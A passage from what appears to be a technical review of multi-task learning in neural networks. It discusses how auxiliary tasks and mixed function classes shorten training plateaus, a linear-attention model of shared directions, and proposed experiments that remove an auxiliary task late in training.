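An auxiliary weight of 1 still gives no gain with nonlinear units. The best auxiliary weight now depends on the individual output weights as well as on ρ. In random samples it was always below 0.41 for units with an S-shaped response, but it was sometimes higher for ReLU units. The formulas matched simulations at a learning rate of 0.01 and became less accurate as the rate approached 1.

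These results apply to students that get close to the teacher's weights, and many don't. Milanesio and colleagues simulated 900 students with S-shaped units, combining 30 teachers with 30 random starts. Adding the auxiliary task raised the number that reached the error predicted by the theory from 457 to 825. In 374 cases only the joint network succeeded, and in six only the single-task network did. The theory doesn't cover this effect, and some of the failed runs may just have been slow, but the difference is much larger than the 17% gain near the solution.

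### Mixed function classes and shorter plateaus

During training for in-context learning, the loss often stays flat for thousands of steps and then falls suddenly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that mixing different kinds of function in the training data made this plateau much shorter. Each training sequence contains 120 random inputs of ten numbers each and the outputs of one hidden function. The kinds of function include linear regression; quadratic regression, where the output is a weighted sum of products of the input numbers; and parity, where the output is the product of the signs at two or three hidden positions in the input.

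They trained 12-layer transformers on every combination of six such function classes, with three seeds each. The table shows how many steps it took on average to leave the plateau:

| Classes trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two signs | Parity of three signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
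| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 3,200 | 4,700 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The classes shared each batch of 64 sequences equally, so the speed-up did not come from extra data. Linear regression took about 2.3 million sequences to leave the plateau when trained alone, but only about 20,000 of its own sequences in the six-class mixture. The speed-up persisted when one class made up half of the mixture, and also appeared in two non-transformer architectures. However, all runs used the same learning rate, so the single-class plateaus might have been shorter with a better one.

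During the plateau, the network recognises the function class but does not yet use the examples to work out which function in the class produced them. For each input, it gives the answer that is correct for most functions in the class. For the parity of two signs, an input with five plus signs and five minus signs has 45 possible pairs, and 25 of them have a negative product, so answering "minus" is right 56% of the time. Over all inputs, this strategy reaches 55% accuracy, the same as the networks showed on the plateau.

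Kim and colleagues suggest that the plateau is the time a network takes to learn something common to all the classes, and that training on several classes makes this easier to find. To test this, they trained a network on one class until it left the plateau, then switched it to another. The plateau on the second class was usually much shorter than when a network was trained on that class from scratch. The exact speed-ups are uncertain because plateau lengths varied a lot between runs. For example, one starting point came from a sparse linear regression run that left its plateau after 7,000 steps, while the average for that class was 33,800.

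What the classes have in common is still unknown. One candidate was an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. But starting from a network trained on a task that requires this operation did not shorten the plateaus much.

In some mixtures, one task helps the other but gets no help in return. Learning sequences generated by random automata (simple machines that move between a few states) shortened the plateau in learning quadratic regression, but quadratic regression did not shorten the plateau for the automata sequences. In Xu's networks, adding operations even delayed grokking. One possible reason is that addition and multiplication need the numbers in different orders, whereas Kim and colleagues' tasks all require the network to infer a function from examples. Park's crossing task, which networks learned only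 in joint training, may have had a plateau of the same kind.

### Two task types with directions in common

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the shorter plateau in a model simple enough to analyse. The model has one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax that makes attention weights positive and sum to one. Each task is a linear regression with a hidden coefficient vector. The two types of task draw their vectors from different but overlapping sets of directions.

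Suppose there are 12 directions in total, and each type uses eight of them, so that four are shared. The network can predict correctly once v × λ² = 1 for every direction, where λ measures the query and key weights along that direction and v is a value weight that all directions use. Both start close to zero. The growth rate of λ is proportional to

s × (1 − vλ²) × v × λ,

where s is the strength of that direction in the training data. Because v and λ are tiny at first, growth is very slow, and this produces the plateau.

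A shared direction occurs in both types of task, so its strength is 1/8, compared with 1/16 for a direction that only one type uses. The shared directions therefore grow first. As they grow, they raise v, which speeds up all the others. In a network trained on a single type of task that uses all 12 directions, every direction has a strength of 1/12, so none grows before the others.

If κ is the shared fraction of the directions, Kwon and colleagues find that the mixture leaves the plateau in

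(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

of the time that the single type needs. That is 0.85 for κ = 1/3. The lowest value is 0.83, a saving of about 17%, when κ is about 0.17. There is no saving if the two types share all their directions or none. (The 17% is the same number as in Milanesio and colleagues' theory because the formulas have the same form, with √κ in place of β. The mechanisms are unrelated.)

The result depends on very small starting weights and on an approximation for how the two groups of directions grow together, but the baseline matters more. Kwon and colleagues compare the mixture with one type that covers all 12 directions, not with either of the two types alone. Their formula for a single type gives a time proportional to the square root of its number of directions, which is √8 ≈ 2.83 for one of the two types and √12 ≈ 3.46 for the baseline. The mixture takes 2.93 on the same scale. So in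 this model the second type doesn't speed up the first, but it adds four new directions with almost no extra steps. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the mixtures were faster than any of their classes alone, so the model explains only part of the effect.

Experiments supported the predicted order of learning. One-layer linear attention networks learned the shared directions first and the remaining directions soon afterwards. A six-layer transformer was trained on full regression and on regression that used only half of the coefficients. It learned the half-coefficient task first and the full regression shortly after.

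Kwon and colleagues also show that a second type can improve performance on new tasks. After training on both types, the best linear attention network can solve tasks whose vectors combine directions from the two, even though these combinations never occur in training. With long enough inputs, its error falls to the level of the noise. If the new vectors lie at an angle θ to the space covered in training, the error is q sin²θ higher, where q is the number of directions covered. For q = 10 and θ = 30°, that is 2.5 out of a possible 10. A single type that spans the same directions does equally well, so only the covered space matters. Unlike the faster start, this gain comes from a change in the best solution.

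### A gain that speed can't explain

In Kim and colleagues' experiments every training sequence is new, so memorising does not help and the only benefit of the added task is faster learning. In the arithmetic experiments the network sees the same examples many times and is tested on the rest of the table. Faster training alone would not change the accuracy on these held-out examples at a given training loss.

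In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) found that adding a task often changes the course of training. They split a set of clothing images into two halves of 25,000 and used one half as the main task. Adding the other half as an auxiliary task improved test accuracy, while adding it with shuffled labels reduced test accuracy. Both differences appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and lasted for the rest of training. The helpful task here amounts to more data for the same problem, but the same early gaps appeared on other image tasks and on language tasks.

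They then measured three properties that researchers have used to explain such gaps: sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly), how strongly the outputs respond to the weights early in training, and how well the gradients of different examples agree. Joint training on the clothing images improved these properties whether the added task helped or hurt generalisation. The amount of conflict between the tasks' gradients did not predict generalisation either. These were mostly ordinary image and language networks, so the result may not hold for grokking, but it shows that smoother training is not enough to explain better generalisation.

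An added task can also act as a penalty on some solutions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning* (Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou, 2026) shows that for large perceptron problems, combining related tasks is equivalent to training on one task with extra penalty terms. In its simulations, adding tasks also postponed double descent, in which test error rises as a model nears the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again. This is closer to the compression explanation, because a penalty changes which solution training leads to.

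### Removing the auxiliary task late

If an added task helps through compression, by forcing a simpler solution, a jointly trained network should be simpler than a single-task network with the same accuracy. For example, it should have a lower local learning coefficient on the main task's loss. If the added task only makes training easier, by shortening a plateau, a single-task network that eventually succeeds should be just as simple as the joint one. The added task should then also help networks with plenty of spare capacity, as it did in Kim and colleagues' 12-layer transformers.

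Taking the auxiliary task away, or introducing it late, would separate the explanations further:

| How the added task helps | If it is removed late in training | If it is added only late |
|---|---|---|
| It averages out label noise | The error returns to the single-task level | The full gain appears |
| It shortens a plateau | The gain remains | It helps only networks still on the plateau |
| It changes which solution is simplest | The gain fades if weight decay favours another solution for the main task alone | The gain appears if training can still reach the shared solution |

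Both et al. ran a similar experiment, in which they gradually removed PROD and the network kept its accuracy on ADD. Their networks also had orderly embeddings before they learned ADD, so the added task had probably prepared a solution that the networks could keep using for ADD. This fits the plateau explanation best. However, they did not match the number of ADD examples between the two arms or compare the complexity of the networks.

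A fairer version of the experiment would give every network the same main-task examples in the same order and add any auxiliary examples to them. One group would train on the main task alone, one would train on both tasks throughout, and one would drop the auxiliary task after reaching high accuracy on held-out examples. A fourth would train on the main task plus an auxiliary task with shuffled labels. Using exact labels, as in modular arithmetic, would rule out the averaging of label noise as an explanation. The researchers would have to tune the learning rate separately for each group, since an added loss changes the size of the steps.

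The main-task examples should also stay the same after the auxiliary task is removed. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) finds that even within one task, a network generalises less well if it sees the data in separate portions instead of together. If the researchers changed the main-task data at the same time, they could mistake the resulting drop in generalisation for an effect of the removal.

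The networks would then have to train long enough for weight decay to act, since a few hundred further steps would show very little at a weight decay of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001. If accuracy fell over tens of thousands of steps, the auxiliary task must have been keeping the network at a solution that training on the main task alone does not favour. If accuracy stayed high, the result would be harder to interpret, because the simplest solution for both tasks may also be the simplest for the main task. The complexity measurements would then have to distinguish between the two explanations.
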